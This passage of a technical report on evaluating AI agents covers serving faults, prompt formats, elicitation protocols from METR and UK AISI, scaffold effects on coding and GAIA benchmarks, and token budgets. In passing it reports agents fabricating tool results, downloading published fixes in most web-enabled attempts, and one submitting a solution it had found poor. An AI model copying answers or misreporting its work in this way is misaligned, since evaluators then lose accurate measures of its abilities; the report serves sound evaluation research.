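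The check can also miss small faults. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% with a standard error of 2.0 points, so a problem that lowered the score by two or three points would be hard to distinguish from chance. Passing it is common, since Epoch AI found that most developers' published GPQA scores closely match its own runs. AIME 2026 is a better test of long outputs, but it still doesn't involve a conversation with tools.

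A stronger check would also reproduce a published agent score. Moonshot AI's checks on hosts include questions and answers, tool calls and the full SWE-bench coding test. The company estimates that the whole set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, which is little compared with what a full evaluation requires. The public release doesn't include the coding test, so outsiders would have to build it themselves.

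A serving fault could also lower an open model's score on SWE-bench Verified, where CAISI's scores tend to be lower than developers' own. CAISI attributes the gap to differences in prompt, scaffold and budget, which is more likely because it also tends to get lower scores for models it doesn't host. Reproducing the developer's score with the developer's scaffold would settle the question.

### A prompt format worth 5 to 10%

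A correctly served model can still score lower because of how the tester words the prompt. In CAISI's mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% higher with the Z.ai format, which simply asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score.

A gain of that size is large on tests where the model makes few mistakes. With the format, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on OTIS-AIME 2025, 95.5% on PUMaC 2024 and 97.8% on SMT 2025, all based on advanced high-school competition problems. If the 5–10% means percentage points, the format removed more than half of the model's errors on each test. GLM-5.2 came second of five models on SMT 2025 and third on OTIS-AIME 2025. A score five points lower would have put it last on both.

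CAISI doesn't explain why the format helped. It may have improved the model's reasoning, or it may only have made the final answer easier for the grading program to find. In the second case, the score without the format would have been lower because the grading program missed correct answers.

The other models may have had room to improve too. DeepSeek V4 Pro's mathematics scores in the July report match those CAISI published in May, before Z.ai released GLM-5.2, so they presumably came from a different prompt. It is unknown whether Z.ai's format would have helped DeepSeek's model. Following each developer's advice is a fair rule, but it favours developers who publish good advice.

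Prompts don't always matter this much. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeating the same setup produced similar variation. A tester has to measure the effect for each model and type of task.

### How tuning works

The faults described so far have known remedies, many of which are in the developer's documentation. Further improvement requires finding out why this particular model fails, and the score is little help with that. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, which describes work at UK AISI, points out that a tester cannot tell from the pass rate alone whether further engineering would let the model solve more tasks.

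Suppose a tester has 60 tasks and sets aside 20 for development. The agent fails 12 of the 20, and in five of those failures it writes instructions for a human to carry out and then stops, apparently because it is responding as a chat assistant would. The tester adds a sentence to the prompt explaining that no human will help, runs the 20 tasks again and moves on to the next most common problem. When further changes stop improving the score, the tester freezes the setup and runs it on the other 40 tasks, which played no part in its design. Only the score on those 40 tasks is a fair estimate of the agent's performance. If the agent now solves 80% of the development tasks but 50% of the new ones, the changes probably overfit the development tasks, meaning that they exploit details that don't recur elsewhere.

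Under METR's elicitation guidelines, the tester starts with the best available scaffold and at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools, then repeatedly looks for the most important causes of failure on the development tasks. The tester must fix every fault that is easy to fix. For the rest, the tester may stop after dealing with every major type of failure, or just the five biggest if new types keep appearing.

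Testers may also repair spurious failures during the final test, which gives them a lot of discretion, so METR proposes several checks. An outside reviewer reads the final transcripts to confirm that each remaining failure should count. The tester applies the whole procedure to a familiar reference model to see whether the result is plausible. If overfitting seems likely, a less heavily tuned agent attempts the same test for comparison.

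At the end, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically. METR suggests checking this declaration later by asking another team to try. Palisade Research has tried a more open version, in which outside teams entered their own AI agents in hacking competitions. Open-weight models suit this approach well because anyone can work on them without the developer's permission.

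UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* covers the related task of measuring what a particular technique adds. Under its checklist, researchers choose a baseline, decide in advance what type of analysis they will do, and run a small pilot study. They also have to prevent leakage of information from the test tasks into the agent's design. Another part covers fixing the agent's egregious failures, making sure it uses its tools properly, and trying prompting techniques that might help. Researchers report both failed and successful techniques, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures.

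UK AISI also uses such experiments to represent different attackers. An amateur might write a better prompt, while a well-funded group could build a system of several cooperating agents. One model can therefore have several relevant scores, each for a different level of attacker skill and funding.

NAAIMES (2026), the official guidance from the international network of government institutes, covers this subject in less detail and leaves scaffold design to more specialised documents, including METR's example protocol.

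METR hoped that a small, experienced team could follow its guidelines within a month, but warned that finding and correcting failures during the final test may take a lot of labour. It also acknowledged that the result could still be too low if fixable weaknesses don't show up as recognisable failures, or too high if testers excuse failures that reflect a real lack of ability. METR spent only one workday on each DeepSeek and Qwen model. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks on each of two models in its main time-horizon study (or possibly on the two combined) and less on the others.

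### What tuning has returned

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) built a deliberately simple scaffold with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and limited each run to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. With this scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified. The best public scaffold known to use the same model reached 62.2%.

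Tuning time does not explain the whole 29-point difference. The leading scaffolds typically gave the model more computation per task, and many had separate prompts for steps this benchmark requires, such as isolating the bug and writing tests. Some of that work would not carry over to other tasks. On Cybench, a hacking benchmark, Pimpale and colleagues found much less difference between simple and better-developed setups, probably, they thought, because far fewer people had tried to improve scores on it. If so, a small gap between a basic score and the best public score may only reflect a lack of effort to improve scores.

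METR noticeably improved DeepSeek-R1's results on its development tasks with under a week of tuning, though it gave no figure. The remaining problems included made-up tool results and a tendency to return several tool calls when METR had asked for one. METR thought that basic further training for agent work might help significantly. It had a similar difficulty with OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024. METR found that o1-preview did not outperform the best public models it had tested, but it could not confidently put an upper limit on the model's capabilities, because small changes to the scaffold had brought substantial gains and many of the remaining failures still looked fixable when the access period ended.

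Developers have since trained their models specifically to work as agents, which might leave less for testers to add. Simple setups do much better now. Pimpale and colleagues forecast that by January 2026 the best models would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 87% with a lot. CAISI measured 79% for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, using only Inspect's standard ReAct agent. In July, CAISI reported 87.1% for the newer Claude Opus 4.8 in the same kind of setup, about the score forecast for January with a lot of elicitation.

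These scores show that a basic scaffold is no longer the obstacle it was in 2024, but not how much a better one would add. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecast might be too low because it ignored the growing amount of computation models use to reason. Measuring the return on tuning requires running the same model in two setups. Epoch AI's largest scaffold difference for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified, 15 percentage points, is about half the gain for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which suggests that returns have fallen. Part of that fall comes from measuring gains in percentage points, though. Going from 33% to 62.2% removes 44% of a model's failures, and going from 60% to 75% removes 38%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also estimates that 5–10% of the tasks are faulty, which limits how far any setup can raise the score.

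In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, task environments and token limits for this benchmark, and scores rose significantly when it retested key models. It changed all three at once, so the scaffold's contribution is unclear. The current version offers file-editing tools in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's styles, partly because other developers often adopt them. Starace expected the most capable models to depend less on their scaffold, but found that they did not.

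Training models as agents has probably made general advice such as "check your work" less useful, because a good agent already follows it. It has also made models more dependent on the exact conditions they were trained under. METR could improvise a command format for DeepSeek-R1, which had no native one, but Kimi K2 produced less than a fifth of its usual valid tool calls when the server mishandled its template. A tester with only a day for a new open model is therefore likely to do better by first checking the tool calls and the handling of earlier reasoning than by rewriting the prompt.

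## How the program around the model changes the score

Once a server runs an open-weight model correctly, the scaffold is the easiest part of the setup to replace because a new one requires no retraining. Researchers disagree about how much the choice of scaffold matters. In some comparisons from 2025 and 2026, one scaffold nearly doubled a model's score, while in others the scores from two scaffolds differed no more than those from two runs of the same scaffold.

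### What each part does

Most scaffolds combine several of these parts.

| Part | What it does | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Loop | Returns the result of each action and asks for the next | The model guesses at a repair without ever seeing an error message |
| Tools | Let the model run commands, search files or browse | The model knows the next step but has no way to take it |
| File editing | Changes chosen lines and reports whether the change worked | A clumsy command damages the rest of the file |
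| Context summaries | Shorten old messages as the record grows | The run ends because the record no longer fits in the model's input |
| Planning | Keeps a list of steps in view | The model forgets a requirement or repeats finished work |
| Self-checking | Makes the model test or review its work | The model submits a repair that breaks something else |
| Choice among candidates | Samples several possible actions and picks one | One unlucky sample sends the whole run the wrong way |
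| Stopping rule | Ends the run, or tells the model to continue | The model quits early or goes round in circles |

Any of these parts can also lower the score. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, tested several of them separately on ProgramBench, where the agent must rebuild a program from scratch and can run the original to see how it behaves. They started with mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold that gives the model only a command line. Adding tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files raised the score of the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro by 3.5 percentage points.

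Specialised subagents raised the score more, by 4.5 points. A subagent is an extra copy of the model that starts with an empty record, does one job and reports back. Here the jobs were studying the original program, comparing its output with the new program's, and reviewing the final submission. Subagents for general stages of software development, such as requirements analysis and architecture design, lowered the score. A to-do list helped slightly.

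Context summaries lowered V4 Pro's score by 3.9 points. With them, the model read 77% less text but also took 62% fewer steps, and Hu and colleagues think the summaries dropped requirements and debugging details that it needed later. Summaries are more useful to a model that can take in little text at once. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an experiment in which a context-management package nearly doubled a small model's score when the model's context was limited to 20,000 tokens.

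With all the parts switched on, V4 Pro's score rose from 45.1 to 51.4, close to the 52.8 it reached in Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent. The 6.3-point gain was smaller than the 8 points that the file tools and specialised subagents had added separately. The trajectories suggest that some of the gain came from a change in how often the agent tried out the program it was asked to rebuild. When that program was jq, a data-processing tool, the agent in the minimal scaffold tried it 133 times, and its own version passed 25% of the tests. In the full scaffold it made 43 trials and passed 68%. On another task, the agent in the minimal scaffold tried the original only three times before it started writing. The full scaffold raised that number to 45, and the share of tests passed rose from 62% to 75%.

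Hu and colleagues ran every model with its written reasoning switched off, which may make a minimal scaffold look worse than it is. When Liu and Han switched off reasoning for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its score fell 11 points in mini-SWE-agent and rose 2 to 3 points in two fuller scaffolds. Their check used only 45 tasks, so the 11-point drop amounts to five tasks and could be partly chance.

### Four scaffolds, step by step

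To fix the web form that crashes on a blank date, a model using ReAct reads the bug report, writes one command, sees the result and writes the next. If it first chooses to edit the wrong file, the scaffold carries out the edit.

Before every action, METR's Triframe scaffold has an advisor subagent suggest a strategy and then several actor subagents propose actions in parallel. One might propose editing a file immediately to fix a crash, and another might propose reproducing the crash first. Rater subagents compare the proposals, and the scaffold carries out the one with the highest rating. This protects the run against a single bad sample, but each action requires several calls to the model.

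Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is closer to ReAct. It takes one action after another in a simple loop, but has a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code also has a simple main loop, but the model can start subagents to search the code or plan the next steps. Both products have much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds, including advice to keep a to-do list on long tasks. Each developer optimised its product for its own models.

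In February 2026, METR published a test of whether that optimisation improves performance. It estimated time horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and Claude Code, and for GPT-5 in Triframe and Codex. To see how far chance could explain the differences, it used a bootstrap, which redraws the results at random many times and recalculates the estimate. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the redrawn samples, so neither was clearly better. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so if anything METR's own scaffold did better.

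METR looked for technical reasons why the commercial products might have done badly. It read transcripts of tasks where they fell far behind, and rescored some runs after finding that the scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. It also gave Claude Code four times as many tokens, which barely changed the preliminary result.

Some of the remaining failures came from features that help in ordinary use. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its run by offering further help, although there was no user to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, discovered at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR thinks that instructions against giving up early could improve both products moderately. It also thinks a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might do much better in Codex than GPT-5 does. The test covers only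 two pairings of model and product, both with closed models, and it could have missed a small difference.

### Gaps of 28 and 36 points

Starace tested five closed models on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Models had three attempts per question at 53 questions from the easiest level and 86 from the next. The scaffolds were the standard ReAct agent for this benchmark, one that divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and one that had the model write a complete plan and then carry it out from a fresh prompt. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater.

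That 28-point gap probably overstates the effect of the loop itself. The ReAct agent had no text editor and a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, so the comparison mixes the effects of the loop and the tools. Opus 4.7 gained about as much from the other structured scaffold, but that scaffold had the same tools as the first, so this gain could also come from the loop or the tools.

A fault in Anthropic's service for fetching web pages ended about a fifth of Opus 4.7's attempts at the harder questions in the two structured scaffolds. The 28-point gap excludes those attempts, and counting them as wrong answers halves it to 14 points. Excluding them could inflate the structured scaffolds' scores if the questions that trigger the fault are harder than average. Starace also ran every model with reasoning switched off.

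Even so, the results are evidence against scaffold effects shrinking steadily as models improve. With the faulty attempts removed, the gap between the best and worst scaffold on the easier questions fell from 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 13 for the more capable Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7, but on the harder questions it was 26, 22 and 28. One possible reason is that some scaffolds help agents recover from errors better than others. Among attempts on the harder questions where a tool call failed, agents still reached the right answer 38% of the time in ReAct and 57% of the time in the scaffold with a planner, actor and rater.

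A larger gap appeared on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post from the team that runs the benchmark, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the team's own scaffold, CORE-Agent, and 78% when Nicholas Carlini, an outside researcher, ran the same model in Claude Code. Repairing faulty grading and removing one impossible task raised the Claude Code score to 95%.

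Switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code didn't help every Claude model. Sonnet 4 rose from 33% to 47% and Sonnet 4.5 from 44% to 62%, but Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points higher with CORE-Agent. The team suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, written for weaker models, had begun to hinder stronger ones, but it could not tell which.

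### Open-weight models and the rerun test

A model given the same task twice may solve it once and fail once, so two scaffolds will produce different scores even if they are equally good. Liu and Han measured this effect by rerunning unchanged setups. They ran seven models, most of them open-weight, in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. The table shows how many of the 45 hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks each model solved, with one number per run.

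| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 10 | 15, 13 | 11, 11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19 (of 43), 20 | 17, 18 | 17, 14 (of 44) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 21, 23 | 22 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 24, 23 | 21, 20 | 27, 27 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 22, 19 | 20, 18 | 18, 18 |
| HY4-Preview | 23, 24 | 26, 24 | 21, 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 | 38 |

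No scaffold consistently scores highest. In the median comparison, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold. Switching models changed the outcome of 26%.

Liu and Han also ran four of the models on most of the remaining SWE-bench Verified tasks, 445 for three of them and 391 for Opus 5.5. This was enough to exclude a difference larger than 5 points in eight of the twelve scaffold comparisons. One clear exception was Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. On the 45 hardest tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. A tester who had tried only one of these two models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how OpenCode affects the other.

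Other comparisons on open models also found small differences in most cases. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested Qwen 3.6 Plus and the open-weight MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Within each model, scores differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, and only the largest difference was distinguishable from zero. Token use per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

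Agents also failed in different ways depending on the scaffold. Vats and Golev found mostly reasoning errors in Goose. In OpenHands-SDK, agents tended to fail at checking their work or to run out of turns, and in OpenCode they sat idle until time ran out. The same patterns appeared with both models, so the scaffolds probably caused them. Two scaffolds with similar scores can therefore leave a tester with different problems to fix.

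*Does your harness matter more than your model?*, from the Belgian research centre imec, also found similar scores but different costs. Qwen3.8-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash each solved between 44% and 52% of 64 coding tasks in Claude Code, Codex and a smaller scaffold called Pi. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a full set of runs cost about $23 in Codex and $45 in either Claude Code or Pi. In Pi, one or two agents per run got stuck producing repetitive gibberish until the four-hour limit. Imec left the affected runs out of Pi's figures, which makes its results look better.

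The agents in imec's test could also use the web, which may have hidden real differences between scaffolds, because an agent that copies the answer doesn't need a good scaffold. Liu and Han discarded their early runs with web access because the DeepSeek and Qwen agents had downloaded the published repair in 71% of attempts.

### Long tasks and short ones

Studies disagree partly because they use different tasks. On 300 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified, Hu and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored almost the same in OpenCode (34.3%) as in mini-SWE-agent (33.7%). On ProgramBench, it scored 7.3 points higher in OpenCode.

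Hu and colleagues found that on bug-fixing, the fuller scaffold generally mattered less as models improved, although the pattern was uneven for DeepSeek's models. On ProgramBench, where models rebuild a program, only the most capable models consistently gained from the fuller scaffold. This may be because bug-fixing follows a fairly fixed routine and usually changes a few functions, while rebuilding a program can take tens of thousands of lines of code. Developers may also have trained their models on tasks similar to bug-fixing. These differences may also explain Starace's results, where the gap shrank with capability on easy questions and stayed large on hard ones.

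However, a fuller scaffold doesn't always help on long tasks. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four models on 58 chains of coding tasks, first in mini-SWE-agent and then in three fuller scaffolds, Codex, OpenHands and Pi. No model scored higher in any of the three. GLM-5.3-Flash lost 29.3 points in Codex, the same scaffold in which it had solved the most tasks for imec. It also broke existing features more often in the fuller scaffolds, in 36–62% of chains against 26% in mini-SWE-agent. The comparison used one attempt per chain, but a 29-point drop is too large to attribute to chance.

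### Models trained for a particular scaffold

Developers increasingly train models inside a scaffold, and what a model learns in one scaffold may not work well in another. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models fine-tuned on trajectories from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when researchers moved them to another. The scores of models without that training varied far less. A tester who uses the same scaffold for every model may therefore put models trained in a different one at a disadvantage.

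Several developers of open models now publish their own scaffolds, but the measured gains so far are modest. Liu and Han ran DeepSeek V4 Flash in DeepSeek's command-line agent, and it solved 21 of the 45 hardest tasks, within the range of the other three scaffolds. Z.ai advertises a 2.4-point gain over Claude Code for ZCode, its scaffold for GLM-5.3. Scores from ten runs of the same setup on SWE-bench Verified can differ by up to 6 points, so a single comparison could easily show a 2.4-point gain by chance.

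Moonshot AI's scaffold made Kimi K2.7 Code somewhat more consistent. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compares Kimi with two closed models on 36 AI research and development tasks, with three attempts at each. Kimi's average score was 0.055 higher in Moonshot's scaffold than in Claude Code, but it was also 0.046 higher in OpenCode, which was not designed for Kimi. The best score from three attempts hardly changed for any model, so the choice among these scaffolds made little difference to what Kimi could do at all, as opposed to how reliably it could do it.

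### Broken connections

Some of the biggest score gaps come from a scaffold that barely works. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) compares seven scaffolds on GLM 5.1, Qwen 3.6-flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and reports substantial differences in the share of bugs they fixed. Hermes Agent came first with all three models, which is some evidence that a scaffold can be better in general. But Liu and Han point out that another scaffold in the same study scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter (the code that connects it to the benchmark) and 73.4% with a complete one.

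A working product can also have a fault that lowers a model's score. When Qwen3.8-27B did badly in OpenCode, Liu and Han traced much of the deficit to responses that the server cut off for exceeding a set length. Claude Code asks the model to continue after a cutoff, but OpenCode does not, and 33 of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended with a cutoff failed. With a higher length limit, OpenCode succeeded in 99 of 146 attempts at the affected tasks instead of 86, which supports the explanation but does not quite prove it.

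Some models would never trigger this fault. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did well in the same scaffold, so a general test of OpenCode might not have revealed it.

### Scaffolds written after release

Older models gained a lot from scaffolds that outsiders wrote later. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects published bug-fixing scores for OpenAI's GPT-4o that range from 23.2% in SWE-agent, which runs the model in a loop with editing tools, to 38.8% in Agentless. Agentless gives the model less freedom, following a fixed procedure that locates the fault, writes several candidate repairs and uses tests to choose one.

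The scaffold also affected the scores of open models from that period. *SWE-Effi* (Fan, Vasilevski and colleagues, 2025) ran five scaffolds on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Qwen3-32B solved 28% in SWE-agent and 48% in Agentless, and Llama 3.3 70B ranged from 4% to 28% depending on the scaffold. The test is small enough that each task is worth two percentage points, but the 20-point gap for Qwen3-32B is still a difference of ten tasks.

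Public scaffolds have not kept raising scores in the same way for recent models. Liu and Han cite a study in which 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold brought no significant gain on a fixed model and nearly doubled token use. Epoch AI reports that its February 2026 upgrade did raise scores, but doesn't give before-and-after figures. Its new scaffold is still a simple loop, so the improvement didn't require subagents or a separate planner.

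Automated search is a newer way to improve a scaffold. One model rewrites the scaffold, another attempts tasks in it, and the first uses the results to write the next version. *Evo-Bench* (2026), for example, gives the rewriting model 20 rounds and 48 hours to improve a scaffold around DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose weights stay fixed.

The reported gains can be large. On TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, *Meta-Harness* (2026) reports 76.4% for its search and 58.0% for Claude Code. With the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, the search scored 37.6% and Claude Code 27.5%, but the best existing scaffold already scored 35.5%. In *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026), two search methods improved the SWE-bench score of Qwen3-4B, a very small open model, by 27.1% and 10.4%, but Claude Opus 4.8 showed no gain on the same benchmark.

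The Meta-Harness search used the same 89 tasks that produced its final score, so some of the gain may not carry over to other tasks. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) compares automated search with simpler methods, such as sampling many attempts, at a similar cost. Automated search did not consistently do better, and its advantage disappeared on tasks it had not used. This is a serious objection to a benchmark score, but it matters less for an attacker with a single target, who can tune the scaffold on that target and doesn't need it to work elsewhere. However, the same attacker might do just as well by trying repeatedly with an ordinary scaffold.

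### DeepSeek V4 Pro's 8% on DeepSWE

DeepSWE is a benchmark of 113 long software tasks that the company Datacurve wrote from scratch. On the original leaderboard, *DeepSWE Measuring frontier coding agents*, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 8% of the tasks, with a margin of 2 points. Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, which are also open-weight models, solved 24% and 18%. V4 Pro's result looks strange beside the 74% that CAISI measured for it on SWE-bench Verified. The DeepSWE score has been disputed, but auditors retracted their findings on solve rates, so the audit provides no corrected figure.

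A setup fault could have lowered V4 Pro's score. According to Epoch AI, the leaderboard counts a run as a failure if the agent runs out of time or its record exceeds the model's input limit, but excludes provider and infrastructure errors from the score. Every model ran in mini-SWE-agent, which doesn't shorten the record. A slow host or a mishandled chat template could also have hurt V4 Pro's score without affecting the other models.

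The scaffold may not explain most of V4 Pro's low score on DeepSWE. On SWE-bench Pro, V4 Pro did almost as well in mini-SWE-agent as in OpenCode, so the model can work with mini-SWE-agent. Low scores on DeepSWE also aren't unique to open models, since Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 10%. If V4 Pro gained the 14 points that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained from OpenCode on hard bugs, it would reach 22%, still slightly below Kimi K2.6.

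*DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), the June revision of the benchmark, lists eight models but not V4 Pro, so it doesn't provide a second measurement. It describes cleaner grading and repairs to some tasks. Most scores moved by a few points, while Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 28% to 37%. Until someone runs V4 Pro in another scaffold and checks its tool calls, the 8% is best treated as the result of one setup, not as a measure of the model's limit.

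Later DeepSWE scores need similar care. LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, notes that Moonshot AI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro in Claude Code rather than the benchmark's usual mini-SWE-agent.

### What plain ReAct may miss

CAISI used Inspect's ReAct agent, and how much this probably lowered scores depends on the benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, a capable open model in a working loop would probably gain only a few points from a more elaborate scaffold. The gain may be larger on PortBench, because rewriting a tool in another language resembles the work in ProgramBench, where fuller scaffolds added 6 to 8 points to V4 Pro's score. These estimates are rough because Inspect's agent isn't identical to mini-SWE-agent and CAISI's models could use their reasoning.

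None of these comparisons measured open-weight models on hacking tasks, so the size of the loss is unknown for the tests that matter most to judgements about danger. Scaffolds may affect scores more in network attacks than in bug-fixing, because attacks are long and open-ended, but that is a guess from other kinds of work.

A tester can look for the worst problems by checking existing trajectories for places where the model hit a length limit, lost its instructions when its context was summarized, or stopped to address an absent user. After fixing these problems, the tester can run a second scaffold that differs in important ways, such as one with file tools and a separate reviewer, and rerun the original for comparison.

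The number of tasks limits what this comparison can detect. Liu and Han calculate that 445 tasks are enough to detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five. With 45 tasks, a tester would miss even a 13-point difference about half the time. CAISI could therefore measure a moderate scaffold effect on SWE-bench Verified with one extra run of each scaffold, while a tester with a few dozen hacking tasks would need many attempts at each task.

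## Token budgets, repeated attempts and feedback

A better scaffold helps only while the agent has tokens left. How far a budget stretches depends on how the tester counts, because an agent re-reads its record before every action and so takes in far more text than it writes. CAISI's weighted tokens discount this reading:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Unique input is presumably text the model reads for the first time, while total input counts the same text again on every turn. CAISI doesn't explain the weights, but they resemble commercial prices in that output has the highest weight and re-read text has almost none.

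### How long 500,000 weighted tokens last

Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens per turn, gets back 1,000 tokens of tool results, and re-reads all earlier turns. After *T* turns, its output counts as 1,000*T* weighted tokens and the tool results as 230*T*. The transcript grows by 2,000 tokens per turn, so total input is about 1,000*T*² tokens, which count as 20*T*² weighted tokens. Setting 20*T*² + 1,230*T* equal to CAISI's budget of 500,000 for SWE-bench Verified gives about 130 turns. By then the model has read about 17 million raw input tokens, and re-reading has used two-thirds of the budget.

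If the model writes 5,000 tokens per turn, mostly reasoning, and the server keeps them all in the record, the equation becomes 60*T*² + 5,230*T* = 500,000, and the budget lasts about 57 turns.

These figures assume a very short opening prompt, no summarizing of old messages, and a context window of at least 260,000 tokens in the first case and 340,000 in the second. They also don't count the model's output as unique input when it is fed back on the next turn. Counting it would shorten the runs slightly, to about 126 and 52 turns.

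CAISI's budget is therefore much larger than it looks, but it runs out sooner for a model that reasons at length. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at its maximum thinking setting and kept the model's earlier reasoning, so the 57-turn case may be closer to that model's actual runs. Under equal weighted budgets, models can spend roughly the same amount but take different numbers of actions.

Doubling the budget doesn't double the length of the run either, because the number of tokens re-read grows with the square of the number of turns. The 1,000-token model would get about 195 turns from the 1 million weighted tokens that CAISI allowed on its hacking challenges. It would get only about 50 turns from UK AISI's larger limit of 2.5 million tokens on narrow tasks, if UK AISI counts every token in full, as it does for its 50-million limit.

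Few attempts on SWE-bench Verified probably reach CAISI's token limit. Vals AI, a benchmarking company, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 on the benchmark in mini-SWE-agent for its September 2026 leaderboard, and the models averaged between 0.76 and 0.96 million tokens per task. In the 1,000-token example, that is about 30 turns and a tenth of CAISI's budget. Some attempts will be much longer than average, but prompts and scaffolding are more likely than the token budget to explain CAISI's low scores on this benchmark.

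### What larger budgets add for closed models

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measures how scores change as the budget grows. Most of the team works at UK AISI. The study covers 12 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, none of them open-weight.

The main experiment tested six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on five benchmarks. Every model ran in the same ReAct-style agent, with a cap of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. When the transcript passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced earlier turns with a summary that the model wrote. The agent could submit an answer, keep working and submit again, up to 999 times, but a separate model ended the attempt after three equivalent answers in a row.

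Each model made five attempts per task under each of two conditions. Without feedback, the agent learned only that the scaffold had saved its answer. With feedback, it learned whether the answer was correct, and the attempt ended at the first correct answer. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with partial credit, the feedback was the agent's score.

McFadyen and colleagues also reused UK AISI's data on two cyber benchmarks (a set of capture-the-flag challenges and "The Last Ones"). Agents in both received feedback on whether they had completed the task.

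The main measure is the cumulative success curve, S(t), which gives the share of attempts that have produced a correct answer within *t* tokens. An attempt that succeeds at 12 million tokens counts as a failure at every smaller budget and as a success at 12 million or more. One long attempt therefore shows what the result would have been at any lower cap. For tasks with partial credit, the curve uses the average score.

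To judge whether a curve is still rising when the test ends, McFadyen and colleagues calculate its growth over the last doubling of the budget:

growth at the cap = [S(cap) − S(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

Growth at the cap is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If success rises from 57% at 25 million tokens to 60% at a cap of 50 million, growth is 3 / log10(2), or about 10 points. They call growth weak if it is below 1 point.

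| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget | Cap | Gain from typical budget to cap | Still rising at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1M | 10M | 11.7 points | Mostly newer models |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 points | Opus 4.6; also Opus 4 with feedback |
| TerminalBench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 86 | Up to 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 points | All six models |
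| SWE-Bench Pro (bug-fixing) | 100 | Up to 16M | 30M | 0.3 points | Some models |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 points | None |
| Capture-the-flag challenges | 71 | Not compared | 50M | Not compared | All ten models |
| The Last Ones | 1 | Not compared | 100M | Not compared | Three of five models |

The two large gains varied a lot between models, with a spread of 10 to 11 points around each average. FrontierMath's result also comes from only 12 problems, so each is worth more than eight points.

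A very small gain can count as "still rising". With 355 attempts per model on the capture-the-flag challenges, two successes in the second half of the budget are enough to pass the 1-point threshold. Other UK AISI results suggest that late gains on hacking tasks are larger than that. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, found that about 8% of the institute's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

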